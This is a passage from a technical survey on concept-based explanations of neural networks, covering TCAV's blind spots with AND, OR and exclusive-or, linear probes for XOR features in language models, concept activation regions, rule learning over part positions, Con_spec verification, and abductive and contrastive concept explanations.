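The two heads differ only in the constant, which disappears when one takes a slope. Their gradients are therefore identical at every picture, so no score computed from the gradients can distinguish the heads. Converting the output to a probability does not help, because the usual conversion multiplies each slope by a positive number, which leaves its sign unchanged.

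A high TCAV score cannot show whether a concept is necessary for a prediction, as in an AND formula, or sufficient for it, as in an OR formula. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili give the example of a network that diagnoses flu. A doctor would want to know whether the network diagnoses flu only in patients with a fever, or in every patient with a fever.

Exclusive-or is a worse case. If the output is a + b − 2ab, which is 1 for objects in the class and 0 for the others, the slope is 1 − 2b for striped and 1 − 2a for triangle.

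| Object in the class | Slope for striped | Slope for triangle |
|---|---|---|
| striped only | 1 | −1 |
| triangle only | −1 | 1 |

If the class contains equally many of each, both concepts score 0.5. A random direction usually scores 0.5 too, so the significance test would reject both concepts, even though the class depends only on them. The smoothed vote of α-TCAV also gives 0.5, because it replaces the slopes 1 and −1 with Φ(α) and Φ(−α), which always average 0.5.

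If 80% of the class's pictures show objects that are only striped, stripes score 0.8 and triangles 0.2. These scores only reflect how many pictures of each kind the analyst collected, but a reader would conclude that stripes favour the class and triangles count against it. Averaging over the class hides the answer, but an analyst who examined the individual slopes separately for the two kinds of object would find it.

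Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also found a misleading result in a trained network. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, on photographs of cats and dogs with the correct word written on each, and tested it on all four combinations of animal and caption. The slope of the output "dog" along the direction for the caption "cat" was positive for every test picture, so the TCAV score would be 1, even though no dog in the training pictures had that caption. A non-linear concept classifier gave similar slopes, so the flat boundary probably did not cause the result.

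*Cause and Effect* instead looks for counterexamples. If the network requires a concept for a class, it should detect that concept in every picture it puts in the class. The paper checks this and three similar relations by comparing the class output with the output of a concept classifier. For the caption "cat" and the class "dog", the measure for "never together" was 0.96, where 0.5 means no relation. The method distinguishes a necessary concept from a sufficient one, but it does not establish causation, despite the paper's title, because two outputs can go together on the test pictures without one depending on the other.

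### Where formulas become long

A formula in DNF can express any true-or-false function of its predicates, since the truth-table recipe works for every table with a true row, and striped AND NOT striped covers the table with none. The difficulty is length. Suppose a class contains every picture with at least three of five concepts. A weighted sum expresses this with five equal weights:

a + b + c + d + e > 2.5

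In DNF it takes ten ANDs of three literals each, one for every way of choosing three concepts from five:

(a AND b AND c) OR (a AND b AND d) OR … OR (c AND d AND e)

A DNF for a majority of five concepts needs at least ten ANDs. If a picture has only a, b and c, some AND in the formula must hold for it. If that AND did not contain c, it would also hold for a picture with only a and b, which is outside the class. The same goes for a and b, so the AND must contain all three concepts, and it cannot hold for a picture with a different set of exactly three. There are ten ways to choose three of the five concepts, and each needs its own AND. A majority of 11 concepts needs 462 ANDs and a majority of 21 needs 352,716, while the weighted sums need only 11 and 21 weights.

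Formulas outside DNF can be shorter. A majority of three concepts takes six literals in DNF but only five as

(a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))

This no longer reads as a list of separate rules, though. Most people would rather read "at least two of the three", which involves counting as well as AND, OR and NOT.

Exclusive-or with many concepts is also awkward to write as a formula. Every AND in its DNF must include every concept, because changing any one concept changes the answer. Each AND therefore covers a single row of the truth table, and the output is true in half the rows. For ten concepts, the DNF needs 512 ANDs and 5,120 literals.

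Plain predicates also don't record how strongly a concept is present. Suppose a network adds up two signs of arthritis, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls the knee severe when the total is above 1.2. It calls a knee with values 0.7 and 0.65 severe, because they total 1.35, but not one with values 0.6 and 0.55, which total 1.15. Rounding at 0.5 turns both pairs into "true, true", so a formula over these predicates can't distinguish the two knees.

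To separate them, the analyst can add predicates with more cut-offs. Writing s and r for the two signs, one possibility is

(s > 0.4 AND r > 0.8) OR (s > 0.6 AND r > 0.6) OR (s > 0.8 AND r > 0.4)

Every knee that satisfies this formula is severe, but the formula misses a knee with the values 0.7 and 0.55, whose total is 1.25. On a graph of s against r, each AND describes a rectangle, while the network's boundary is a sloping line. Adding cut-offs makes the rectangles follow that line more closely but lengthens the formula. The weighted sum is short and misses no severe knees, and it also shows how far a knee is from the boundary.

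Even when a short formula exists, finding it may be hard. *Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) defines the explanation of a single case as the shortest formula that gives the right answer for that case and guarantees the same answer wherever else it holds. The explanation is "striped AND triangle" for a red striped triangle, and "NOT striped" for a solid triangle outside the class. This definition excludes colour, which Barbiero and colleagues' method may include when it explains a single picture.

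Jaakkola and colleagues prove that, even when the classifier is already a logical formula, deciding whether an explanation of a given length exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Roughly, a computer has to search through the short formulas and check each one for counterexamples among all possible inputs. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, whose solutions can be checked quickly. In tests on two standard puzzles, the running time grew exponentially with the size of the puzzle, and explaining why an arrangement was not a solution took longer than explaining why one was. These results are a reason to expect practical methods to settle for a fairly short formula instead of the shortest.

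### Combinations the network has already computed

The proof about exclusive-or concerns sums of two concept values, but a direction is a sum of activations, and the activations may contain more than the two concepts. This is the main reply on behalf of directions. Suppose the next layer keeps a and b and adds a third unit:

c = max(0, a + b − 1)

This unit, c, is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise. The sum a + b − 2c is then 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise. A flat boundary where the sum equals 0.5 now separates exclusive-or, and its normal vector points along (1, 1, −2). An analyst who collected pictures of "striped or triangular but not both" objects could fit a direction to them. If the class output followed that sum, the combined concept would have a TCAV score of 1.

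However, the analyst has to think of the combination first, because the scores for stripes and triangles don't suggest it. The direction also has only a single label that the analyst chose, unlike a formula, which shows the parts and how they combine.

Even the original two units are enough to express exclusive-or if we allow two thresholds. The sum a + b is 0, 1 or 2, and exclusive-or holds when it lies between 0.5 and 1.5. *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (2018) uses such intervals to learn functions that no single threshold can separate. One direction is therefore enough in this case, but the classifier behind a CAV fails because it uses only one threshold.

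In the two-unit layer, a support vector machine trained on the four possible objects puts the boundary for AND at a + b = 1.5 and the boundary for OR at a + b = 0.5. Both boundaries have the normal vector (1, 1), so "striped AND triangle" and "striped OR triangle" have the same CAV. The boundaries differ only in the constant, which TCAV discards.

Trained networks do compute combinations that a direction can then represent. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) studies transformers, the kind of network behind language models, trained to predict a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. Under one rule, a cell's next value is the exclusive-or of its current value and its two neighbours' values. After the first layer, a linear classifier could partly recover the neighbours' values but did no better than chance on the exclusive-or. After the second layer, it recovered the exclusive-or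 with 98.4% accuracy. This is what the argument predicts, although these networks needed exclusive-or for their task.

### Exclusive-or in language models

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) reported a surprising case in which a language model had linear directions for exclusive-or with no apparent need for them. Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about which country a city is in. Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A linear classifier on the model's activations detected almost perfectly whether a statement began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. A classifier that detected only OR would be right in three of the four combinations, so the baseline is 75% rather than 50%. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the classifier's accuracy no longer exceeded 75%.

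Marks found this puzzling because it seemed to imply that concept directions should fail on new data. Suppose an analyst fits a direction for true statements using only statements that begin with "Alice". In these examples, "true" and "exactly one of true and Bob" always agree, so a classifier fitted to them could learn either. On statements that begin with "Bob", the two always disagree. Yet the classifier that Marks fitted to the Alice statements worked well on the Bob statements, probably because the activations vary much more along the directions for plain features than along those for their combinations.

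The finding did not hold everywhere. One reader tried a similar test on another model, combining the name with the sentiment of product reviews. Accuracy was above 90% for each feature but at most 75% for the exclusive-or. In a small model, Pythia-70m, readers found accuracy above 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. One suggestion was that the model computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, and that a classifier can detect this small difference.

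Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, later showed how one layer can make every combination of two inputs readable. A toy network with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons was trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. After training, each neuron's weight for each input had roughly one of two values, one positive and one negative, in no apparent pattern. For any two inputs a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to the signs of their weights for a and b. The table labels each group by these signs and gives its typical activations, ignoring the other inputs.

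| a | b | P (+, +) | Q (+, −) | R (−, +) | S (−, −) | 4(P − Q − R + S) | (20/3)(Q + R − 2S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second-to-last column is AND, and the last is exclusive-or. Every other truth table for two inputs is also a weighted sum of the four groups, so the same layer has a direction for each one.

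This also offers an answer to Marks's puzzle. Reading a single input from the four groups takes weights of at most 4, while exclusive-or takes weights of up to 13.3. The usual methods for fitting a classifier penalise large weights, so they tend to produce one that reads the single input when both features fit the examples.

Newgas got a similar pattern of readout weights when the first layer's weights were random and fixed. Combinations may be readable simply because a layer mixes many inputs, even if the layer wasn't trained to compute them. But the shuffled LLaMA is evidence against this explanation for real language models, and the toy network's error grew quickly when more inputs had to be combined. So it is still unclear how generally language models represent such combinations.

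A network also does not necessarily use every combination that can be read from its activations. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examines a transformer that finds a given digit of a number in a given base. Linear classifiers could predict the intermediate steps of the textbook calculation almost perfectly from its activations. But they could already predict some steps fairly well before training, when the network could not do the task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a stronger test from earlier work, in which researchers remove the direction and measure how much the network's performance changes.

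### Concepts in separate clusters

A concept can resist a flat boundary even if a person would consider it simple. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Its last layer has to separate these classes with flat boundaries, but nothing in its training requires it to separate striped animals from plain ones. Suppose the four classes form clusters at the corners of a square:

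| Class | Activations | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| tiger | (0, 0) | yes |
| lion | (1, 0) | no |
| cow | (0, 1) | no |
| zebra | (1, 1) | yes |

A straight line can cut off any one corner, so it can separate any one class from the other three. But no line can separate the two striped classes from the other two, because the striped classes are at opposite corners, and grouping opposite corners together is the negation of exclusive-or.

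Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a concept activation region, which may consist of several separate parts. They measure the closeness of two activation vectors with a function such as exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. The density of the concept at a point is the point's average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones. At the point (0.2, 0), near the tigers, the average closeness is 0.58 to the striped clusters and 0.44 to the others, so the density is positive (0.14) and the point counts as striped. For large sets of examples, they fit a support vector machine with the same closeness measure, which gives a similar curved boundary but needs only some of the examples.

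In tests on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, curved boundaries detected concepts in new examples substantially more accurately than flat ones, especially in later layers. This is good evidence that some concepts form clusters that a single direction describes badly, but it is not evidence against directions in general. In the same study, flat boundaries identified the five grades that doctors give a tumour with 90–100% accuracy in a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer.

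A region does not have one direction, so TCAV's slope is no longer available. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with

TCAR = pictures of the class that lie in the region / all pictures of the class

They compared both scores with the true share of each class that has the concept, according to human labels. The table gives the correlations.

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
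| heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

"Concept Activation Regions" concludes that TCAR reflects the link between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. The comparison favours TCAR by design, because TCAR measures how often a concept is present, while TCAV measures how the output responds to the concept. If every striped triangle in the data were red, red would have a TCAR of 1 even if the network ignored colour. A low correlation between TCAV scores and the labels is therefore not necessarily a fault in TCAV.

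The concept classifier of Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili has the same structure as the network's own head, which allows a more flexible boundary than a linear classifier's. It detected captions in an early layer where a linear classifier failed. But a flexible classifier may learn to compute the concept itself from whatever is in the activations. Researchers have checked for this in language models by giving words random labels and seeing whether the classifier can learn those as well. If it can, its accuracy on the real concept is poor evidence that the network represents that concept.

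### The same parts in different positions

In the original Elements pictures, which hold several objects, no formula over striped(x) and triangle(x) can express that the same object has to be both. For this one needs first-order logic, in which variables can stand for objects inside the picture:

there is an object o in x such that striped(o) AND triangle(o)

First-order logic can also express "for all" and relations between objects. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) gives an example of each. A wheel rim may pass inspection because all its air holes are smaller than half a millimetre. A tower differs from a bungalow in that its windows are above one another rather than side by side.

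The idea was tested on an artificial dataset of faces called Picasso. In half the pictures, the eyes, nose and mouth are in the right places, and in the other half they are mixed up. Every picture contains the same parts, so any formula over "has a nose", "has a mouth" and "has eyes" gives the same answer for all of them. Its fidelity to an accurate network would be about 50%, and a weighted sum over the same predicates would do no better.

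Rabold and colleagues trained three image networks to recognise the correct faces, and all were more than 99% accurate. To explain a network, they fitted a linear classifier for each part of the face and applied it at every position in a layer's grid of activations. This gave a rough mask for each part, and they took the middle point of each mask. They then recorded which parts were above or to the left of which others.

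A program called Aleph turned these records into rules. It uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples and known facts. Aleph takes one positive example and writes the most specific rule that covers it. It then looks for a more general rule with fewer conditions, removes the examples that this rule covers and repeats the process until none are left. The researchers gave it 100 pictures, choosing those for which the network was least certain in each class. For the network VGG16, it found one rule, which in words is:

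F is a face if F contains a nose A, a mouth B and another part C, A is above B, and C is above A

The rule determines where the eyes are without mentioning them. Each picture has two places at the top, one in the middle and one at the bottom. A nose that is above the mouth and below something else must be in the middle, so the mouth is at the bottom and the eyes are in the two remaining places at the top.

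On 1,998 test pictures, the rules agreed with the networks almost every time:

| Network | Agreement | Conditions besides a nose A and a mouth B |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.60% | A above B, C above A |
| AlexNet | 99.05% | C left of A, C above A, C above B |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.75% | A above B, C above A |

The experiment shows clearly that relations can express a class that lists of parts cannot. It is weaker evidence about how the networks recognise faces. The networks are more than 99% accurate, so any correct definition of the class would match their outputs about that often, even if the networks used some other cue. The part positions come from the networks' activations, so this information was available to the networks, but Rabold and colleagues did not test whether changing it would change the output. They also assumed that every picture has exactly one nose, one mouth and two eyes,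 all of similar sizes.

With so few parts, ordinary predicates could express the same thing. Once someone defines nose_above_mouth(x) and eye_above_nose(x), a plain AND is enough to combine them, and a direction might even represent each one. This becomes impractical with more concepts, because 1,000 concepts and four spatial relations give almost four million such predicates for pairs of different concepts. A first-order rule can express any of them by combining the names of the parts and relations, and it still works when the number of objects varies.

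The same group later removed the need to choose the concepts in advance. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents CoReX, which finds the filters that contribute most to a network's output and locates the part of the picture that each one responds to. A person can then name these parts, and Aleph learns rules about their positions. In one example, both teapots and vases may have handles and spouts, and one rule identifies a teapot by a spout to the right of the handle. Finzel and colleagues point out that this rule covers only the teapots that face right.

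## Predicates built from concept directions

The rules about noses and mouths combined logical formulas with linear directions, and many other methods do this in the same three steps. A concept direction gives a number for how strongly a concept is present, a threshold or comparison turns that number into a true-or-false predicate, and AND, OR and NOT combine the predicates into a formula.

### From a strength to a predicate

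A common measure of strength is the cosine similarity between the activation vector a and the concept direction v:

strength = (a · v) / (|a| |v|)

The simplest predicate is true when a concept's strength exceeds a threshold, such as 0.20. Another kind is true when one concept is stronger than another. The strengths in this table are invented.

| Picture | wheels | ears | wheels > 0.20 | wheels > ears |
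|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck, close up | 0.34 | 0.06 | true | true |
| truck, far away | 0.21 | 0.05 | true | true |
| truck, further away | 0.19 | 0.04 | false | true |
| dog in a car | 0.24 | 0.29 | true | false |
| bare wall | 0.02 | 0.01 | false | true |

The threshold gives the first two trucks the same value, although their strengths differ a lot, and separates the second from the third, although their strengths are almost equal. The comparison gives all three trucks the same value and needs no threshold, but it ignores the overall level of the strengths, so it is true of the bare wall, which has no wheels, and false of the dog in a car, which has some. It also assumes that the strengths of different concepts are on the same scale.

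When both directions have length 1, the length of a cancels out of the comparison, which becomes

a · (v_wheels − v_ears) > 0

A comparison therefore defines a flat boundary through the origin, much like the one TCAV uses when the analyst replaces the random pictures with a rival concept. Each predicate is linear, so a formula needs connectives to express functions such as exclusive-or.

### A language for specifications

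In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) built a logical language, Con_spec, on such comparisons. Its purpose is to let people write down how a classifier should behave and have a computer check it. The whole syntax fits on one line:

E ::= >(x, con₁, con₂) | predict(x, c) | NOT E | E AND E | E OR E

An expression E is thus a comparison of two concepts in picture x, a statement that the network assigns x to class c, or a combination of shorter expressions. For example,

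predict(x, truck) IMPLIES >(x, wheels, ears)

requires wheels to be stronger than ears whenever the network predicts "truck". (IMPLIES is shorthand, since NOT and OR can express it.) The truth of an expression depends on the network, the picture and the function that assigns strengths to concepts. A proof in Con_spec is only as meaningful as that function.

The language has no basic predicate for "x contains wheels". Mangal and colleagues define one from comparisons:

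hasCon(x, wheels) = wheels is stronger in x than every other concept

Taken literally, this definition lets a picture have only one concept. For a truck to have wheels and be metallic, wheels would have to be stronger than metallic and metallic stronger than wheels. A rule that began "if x has wheels and is metallic" could never apply, so it would be true of every network. In practice, Mangal and colleagues compare a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the picture, such as ears and wings for a truck. This removes the contradiction, but somebody has to decide beforehand which concepts are irrelevant.

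### Eighteen concepts and a borrowed space

The case study used a ResNet18 with 512 activations before a linear head, and RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 images in ten classes. People had labelled the images with 18 attributes, such as wheels, ears, metallic and text. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 6 × 12 = 72 comparisons that should hold for trucks. There were 522 such comparisons across all ten classes.

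The concept directions came from CLIP. Mangal and colleagues put each concept into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and averaged the resulting text vectors. To measure strengths in the ResNet18, they fitted a map from its activations a to CLIP's image vectors:

z = Ma + d

On test pictures, the map had an R² of 0.786, so it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. The comparisons for trucks held on a large share of the truck pictures, both in CLIP and in the mapped ResNet18, except for those involving text, possibly because the strengths for text are on a different scale. These results are good evidence that the directions detect the concepts, but they don't show that the head uses them.

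The map does not reproduce CLIP's vector for every picture. In one example, CLIP correctly classified a plane, but the ResNet18 classified it as a ship. When Mangal and colleagues mapped the ResNet18's activations to CLIP's space and applied CLIP's own classifier, the result was also "ship". A ship that the ResNet18 misclassified as a frog was also still classified as a frog after the mapping.

They correctly present these cases as evidence that the two spaces are not perfectly aligned, but the errors are partly useful for explaining the ResNet18. A map that always produced CLIP's own vector would show what CLIP detects in the picture and hide the ResNet18's mistake. The missing 21% is a larger concern, because an analyst cannot tell whether the ResNet18 lacks that information or encodes it in a form that a linear map cannot recover.

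### Searching for counterexamples

A test on pictures can show that a rule usually holds, but a proof has to cover every activation vector in some region. Mangal and colleagues defined the region as a box. For each of the 512 activations, they took the lowest and highest values among the pictures that the network classified as trucks. A solver then looked for a vector a that met four conditions:

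1. Every activation is inside the box.
2. The head gives "truck" at least as high a score as any other class.
3. The vector z equals Ma + d.
4. In z, ears are stronger than wheels.

All four are linear, because the head is a single linear layer and the length of z cancels out of the comparison. The problem is therefore a linear program, which took at most a few seconds to solve. Any solution is a counterexample to the rule, and if no solution exists, the rule holds everywhere in the box.

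The solver found many counterexamples, even though the tests included only comparisons that held for more than 95% of training pictures. Smaller boxes, drawn around correctly classified pictures or around groups with similar activation patterns, reduced the size of the violations. The boxes in which every comparison held contained only one picture each, and a rule about one picture can be checked without a solver. The same test on CLIP itself produced counterexamples in every case, even in boxes that extended only a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean.

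Many of these counterexamples may not correspond to any picture. Suppose a layer has two activations that always rise together, two truck pictures have the activations (1, 1) and (3, 3), and wheels are stronger than ears wherever 2a₁ > a₂. The rule holds for both pictures, but the box around them includes (1, 3), where it fails. With 512 activations, a box contains an enormous number of such combinations. A counterexample is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the network, and nobody knows how to describe exactly which activations real pictures produce.

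In later work with some of the same authors, Hu and colleagues measured statistically how often such comparisons hold, instead of proving that they do. They used the results to locate faults and to monitor a network while it runs. The statistics offer no guarantee for new pictures, but they are based only on real pictures.

### Minimal sets of concepts

A comparison can show that wheels are strong whenever the network predicts "truck", but not whether the prediction would survive without them. To find out, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) edit the activations in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They adapt definitions that other researchers had developed for input features such as pixels. (That older line of work continues, for example in *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), which extends it to larger networks.)

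Suppose an analyst can keep or erase each concept in a picture's activations. Two kinds of explanation follow:

- An **abductive explanation** is a minimal set of concepts that is sufficient for the prediction. As long as the analyst keeps these concepts, the prediction stays the same, whichever of the others the analyst erases.
- A **contrastive explanation** is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction while the analyst keeps all the others.

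A set is minimal if no smaller set inside it would do. It need not be the smallest one overall.

For example, suppose a picture of a truck has three concepts, and the network responds to erasure as follows:

| Concepts kept | Prediction |
|---|---|
| wheels, metallic, road | truck |
| wheels, metallic | truck |
| wheels, road | truck |
| metallic, road | other |
| any one concept, or none | other |

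The abductive explanations are {wheels, metallic} and {wheels, road}. The contrastive explanations are {wheels} and {metallic, road}, because erasing only metallic or only road does not change the prediction.

Either list determines the other. A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a list. To hit both {wheels} and {metallic, road}, a set needs wheels and one of the other two, so the minimal hitting sets are exactly the two abductive explanations. Conversely, {wheels} and {metallic, road} are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this relationship holds in general for input features. A sufficient set must include something from every contrastive explanation, because if it missed one, the analyst could change the prediction by erasing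 that whole explanation.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. So a complete list of either kind of explanation is enough to identify the irrelevant concepts.

The two lists also correspond to two ways of writing one formula. The abductive explanations give its disjunctive normal form,

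(wheels AND metallic) OR (wheels AND road)

and the contrastive explanations give the opposite arrangement, wheels AND (metallic OR road). The predicates have a different meaning from those in Con_spec, though. Here "wheels" means that the analyst has not erased wheels from this picture's activations, and not that wheels are strong in it.

### Using one list to find the other

With 300 concepts there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations to keep or erase, so the analyst cannot try them all. Canizales and colleagues adapt an algorithm by Ignatiev and colleagues, XpEnum, which uses each list to suggest candidates for the other. In the truck example it could proceed like this:

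1. It keeps nothing, and the prediction changes. Erasing all three concepts is therefore enough to change it. The algorithm tries to restore them one at a time, finds that it can restore wheels, and records {metallic, road} as contrastive.
2. It picks a minimal set that hits this explanation, {metallic}, and keeps only that. The prediction changes again, so erasing wheels and road is enough. Road turns out to be unnecessary, which leaves {wheels} as contrastive.
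3. It picks {wheels, metallic}, which hits both. The prediction stays the same and neither concept can go, so this set is abductive.
4. It picks {wheels, road}, the only other minimal hitting set, and finds that it is abductive too. No candidates remain.

The researchers also used two other searches. One tries every set of up to two concepts. The other takes each explanation that XpEnum found for an individual picture and tests it on all the other pictures in the group.

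### Three ways to erase a concept

Ideally, erasure would reduce one concept's strength to zero and leave all the others unchanged, but concept directions overlap, so the methods are compromises. Suppose wheels has the direction (1, 0), road has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a picture has the vector (3, 1). The table shows the result of erasing wheels with different methods. The last two columns give each vector's dot products with the two directions.

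| Method | New vector | wheels | road |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 1) | 3 | 2.6 |
| subtract the part along wheels | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ortho | (0, 3.25) | 0 | 2.6 |
| SpLiCE | (0.75, 1) | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Simple subtraction removes most of the road as well. Ortho, the new method that Canizales and colleagues propose, finds the nearest vector whose dot product is zero for each erased concept and unchanged for the rest:

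r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

The columns of C are the concept directions, t lists the desired dot products, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of CᵀC, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when the directions are not linearly independent. In the example, Ortho has to more than triple the second coordinate to preserve the road. The resulting vector may be unlike any that a picture produces.

SpLiCE first writes the vector as a sum of a few concept directions with positive weights, here 2.25 × wheels + 1.25 × road. It then deletes the wheels term. The result still has a component along the wheels direction because the road direction points partly the same way. The rebuilt vector can also differ from the original even if the analyst erases nothing. For VGG19, an older image network, this difference alone often changed the prediction, so the researchers did not use SpLiCE there.

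LEACE uses labelled examples to fit a transformation that makes the covariance between the vectors and the concept's labels zero while changing the vectors as little as possible. For a yes-or-no label, pictures with and without the concept then have the same average vector. After this, no linear classifier can detect the concept, but a nonlinear one still might.

All three methods work in CLIP's space. For any other network, a second fitted map has to return the edited vector to the network's own activation space before the head can make a prediction. Canizales and colleagues checked this step with linear models fitted directly to the network's activations. In pictures with wheels but no ears, the measured strength of wheels was 0.92. It fell only to 0.79 after they erased wheels in CLIP's space and mapped the vector back. Erasing ears, which should have made no difference, lowered the strength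 of wheels to 0.84, so more than half of the drop from erasing wheels was not specific to wheels.

The maps were worst for VGG19, which has 4,096 activations at that layer, while CLIP's vectors have only 512 entries. Mapping a vector from one space to the other and back, without erasing anything, lowered the strength of "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44. So an explanation such as "erasing wheels changes the prediction" may describe a vector that still contains most of the wheels concept and has changed in other ways.

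### Hundreds of explanations for one picture

Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on RIVAL10 and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, using 150 to 300 concepts. They explained groups of images on which the network behaved the same way, such as cars it recognised or lakes it mistook for pasture. The table gives the average number of explanations per image that the most thorough search found.

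| Pictures | Network | Erasure | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cars, recognised | ResNet18 | Ortho | 548 | 1,602 |
| cars, recognised | ResNet18 | SpLiCE | 92 | 56 |
| cats, recognised | VGG19 | Ortho | 714 | 337 |
| lakes taken for pasture | VGG19 | Ortho | 10,234 | 665 |

These are not complete lists, because the researchers limited the number of steps. The counts also depend heavily on the erasure method.

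Such numbers are easy to reach when concepts overlap. The vocabulary for cars included taxi, van, wagon and "civic", also a car model. Suppose a network predicts "car" whenever at least three of 20 such concepts remain. Any three of them form an abductive explanation, which gives 1,140 explanations. To change the prediction, the analyst must erase 18 of the 20, which gives 190 contrastive explanations. A reader who receives only one of the 1,140 sets would wrongly conclude that its three concepts are special.

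To shorten the lists, the researchers looked for explanations that apply to many pictures. With the best erasure method for each of the four main groups, five or fewer explanations covered every picture, and with the second-best, ten or fewer were usually enough. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more pictures than longer ones. With Ortho, for instance, the concept "taxi" alone was sufficient for 86% of the recognised cars.

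Full coverage is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts only pictures for which erasing the whole vocabulary changed the prediction, and when each picture has hundreds of explanations, some are likely to recur. A better sign is that coverage fell when the researchers mixed several behaviours together, so the explanations were fairly specific to a behaviour. When they split each group of pictures randomly in half, the five most frequent explanations in each half also mostly overlapped, which would be very unlikely by chance with thousands of candidates. But an explanation can recur because the same error in the map or the erasure recurs. For VGG19 on satellite pictures of annual crops, keeping only "modest" was sufficient for 96% of pictures, and keeping only "memorial" was sufficient for 90%.

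Many explanations also have a minus sign. For 88% of the recognised cars, Ortho gave the one-concept explanation flight(−), where the sign means that the strength of "flight" is below zero. The search ignores signs and only keeps or erases each concept. The sign is added afterwards, in effect by thresholding the strength at zero. So flight(−), although it looks like the literal NOT flight, means that this negative strength is enough to preserve the prediction "car" when every other concept is set to zero.

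Speed depended mostly on whether the erasure method could reuse earlier calculations. With Ortho or SpLiCE, XpEnum processed 700 pictures in 5 to 10 minutes. Trying all sets of up to two concepts took 1.5 to 2 hours, and the search that tests explanations across pictures took about five hours on average with Ortho and two hours with SpLiCE. LEACE must fit a new transformation for every new set of concepts, so XpEnum often exceeded the ten-hour limit before it found any abductive explanation.

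### When restoring a concept changes the prediction

These running times depend on Canizales and colleagues' assumption that the head is monotonic, meaning that if erasing some concepts doesn't change the prediction, restoring any of them doesn't change it either. By definition, a set of two concepts out of 300 is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same under all 2²⁹⁸ ways of keeping or erasing the others. If the head is monotonic, the analyst only needs to check the case where all the others are erased, which takes a single pass through the head.

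Monotonicity rules out exclusive-or and similar behaviour. Suppose the network predicts "truck" only when an odd number of the concepts wheels, metallic and road remain. It predicts "truck" both with all three concepts and with wheels alone, so the quick check accepts {wheels} as sufficient. But restoring metallic leaves two concepts and changes the prediction. The only set that is actually sufficient contains all three.

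The assumption can fail in much more ordinary cases too. Suppose a picture shows a car beside the sea, and the network predicts "car" when this score is positive:

4 × taxi + 3 × road − 4 × sea − 1

With all three concepts, the score is 2. With taxi alone it is 3, so the quick check accepts {taxi}. Restoring the sea concept lowers the score to −1. Any concept that counts strongly enough against the predicted class can break monotonicity, even when the head is a plain weighted sum.

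Under this assumption, an explanation is a formula of kept concepts joined by AND and OR, without NOT. Only 20 functions of three concepts are monotonic, while 104 are linear threshold functions. With four or more concepts, monotonic formulas can again express some rules that weighted sums cannot, such as the earlier one for symptoms, (A AND B) OR (C AND D).

Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by adding up to ten random concepts, one at a time, to the sufficient sets that covered the most pictures. The prediction stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of checks, depending on the network and the group of pictures, and in 72% for cars in the ResNet18. They chose this test because violations are most likely when few concepts remain, and they regard the results as support for the assumption in a probabilistic sense. That reading seems generous for the lower figures. A set that fails in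 more than a quarter of checks does not meet the definition of sufficient, and it would be safer to describe it as enough when everything else is removed.

The published explanations for cars also contain a violation. Taxi alone was sufficient for 86% of the pictures, but erasing six other concepts (drive, flight, animal, wild, hunter and farm) changed the prediction for 19%. These shares total 105%, so at least about 5% of the pictures must be in both groups. In those pictures, keeping only taxi preserves the prediction, but keeping taxi along with every other concept outside the six does not.

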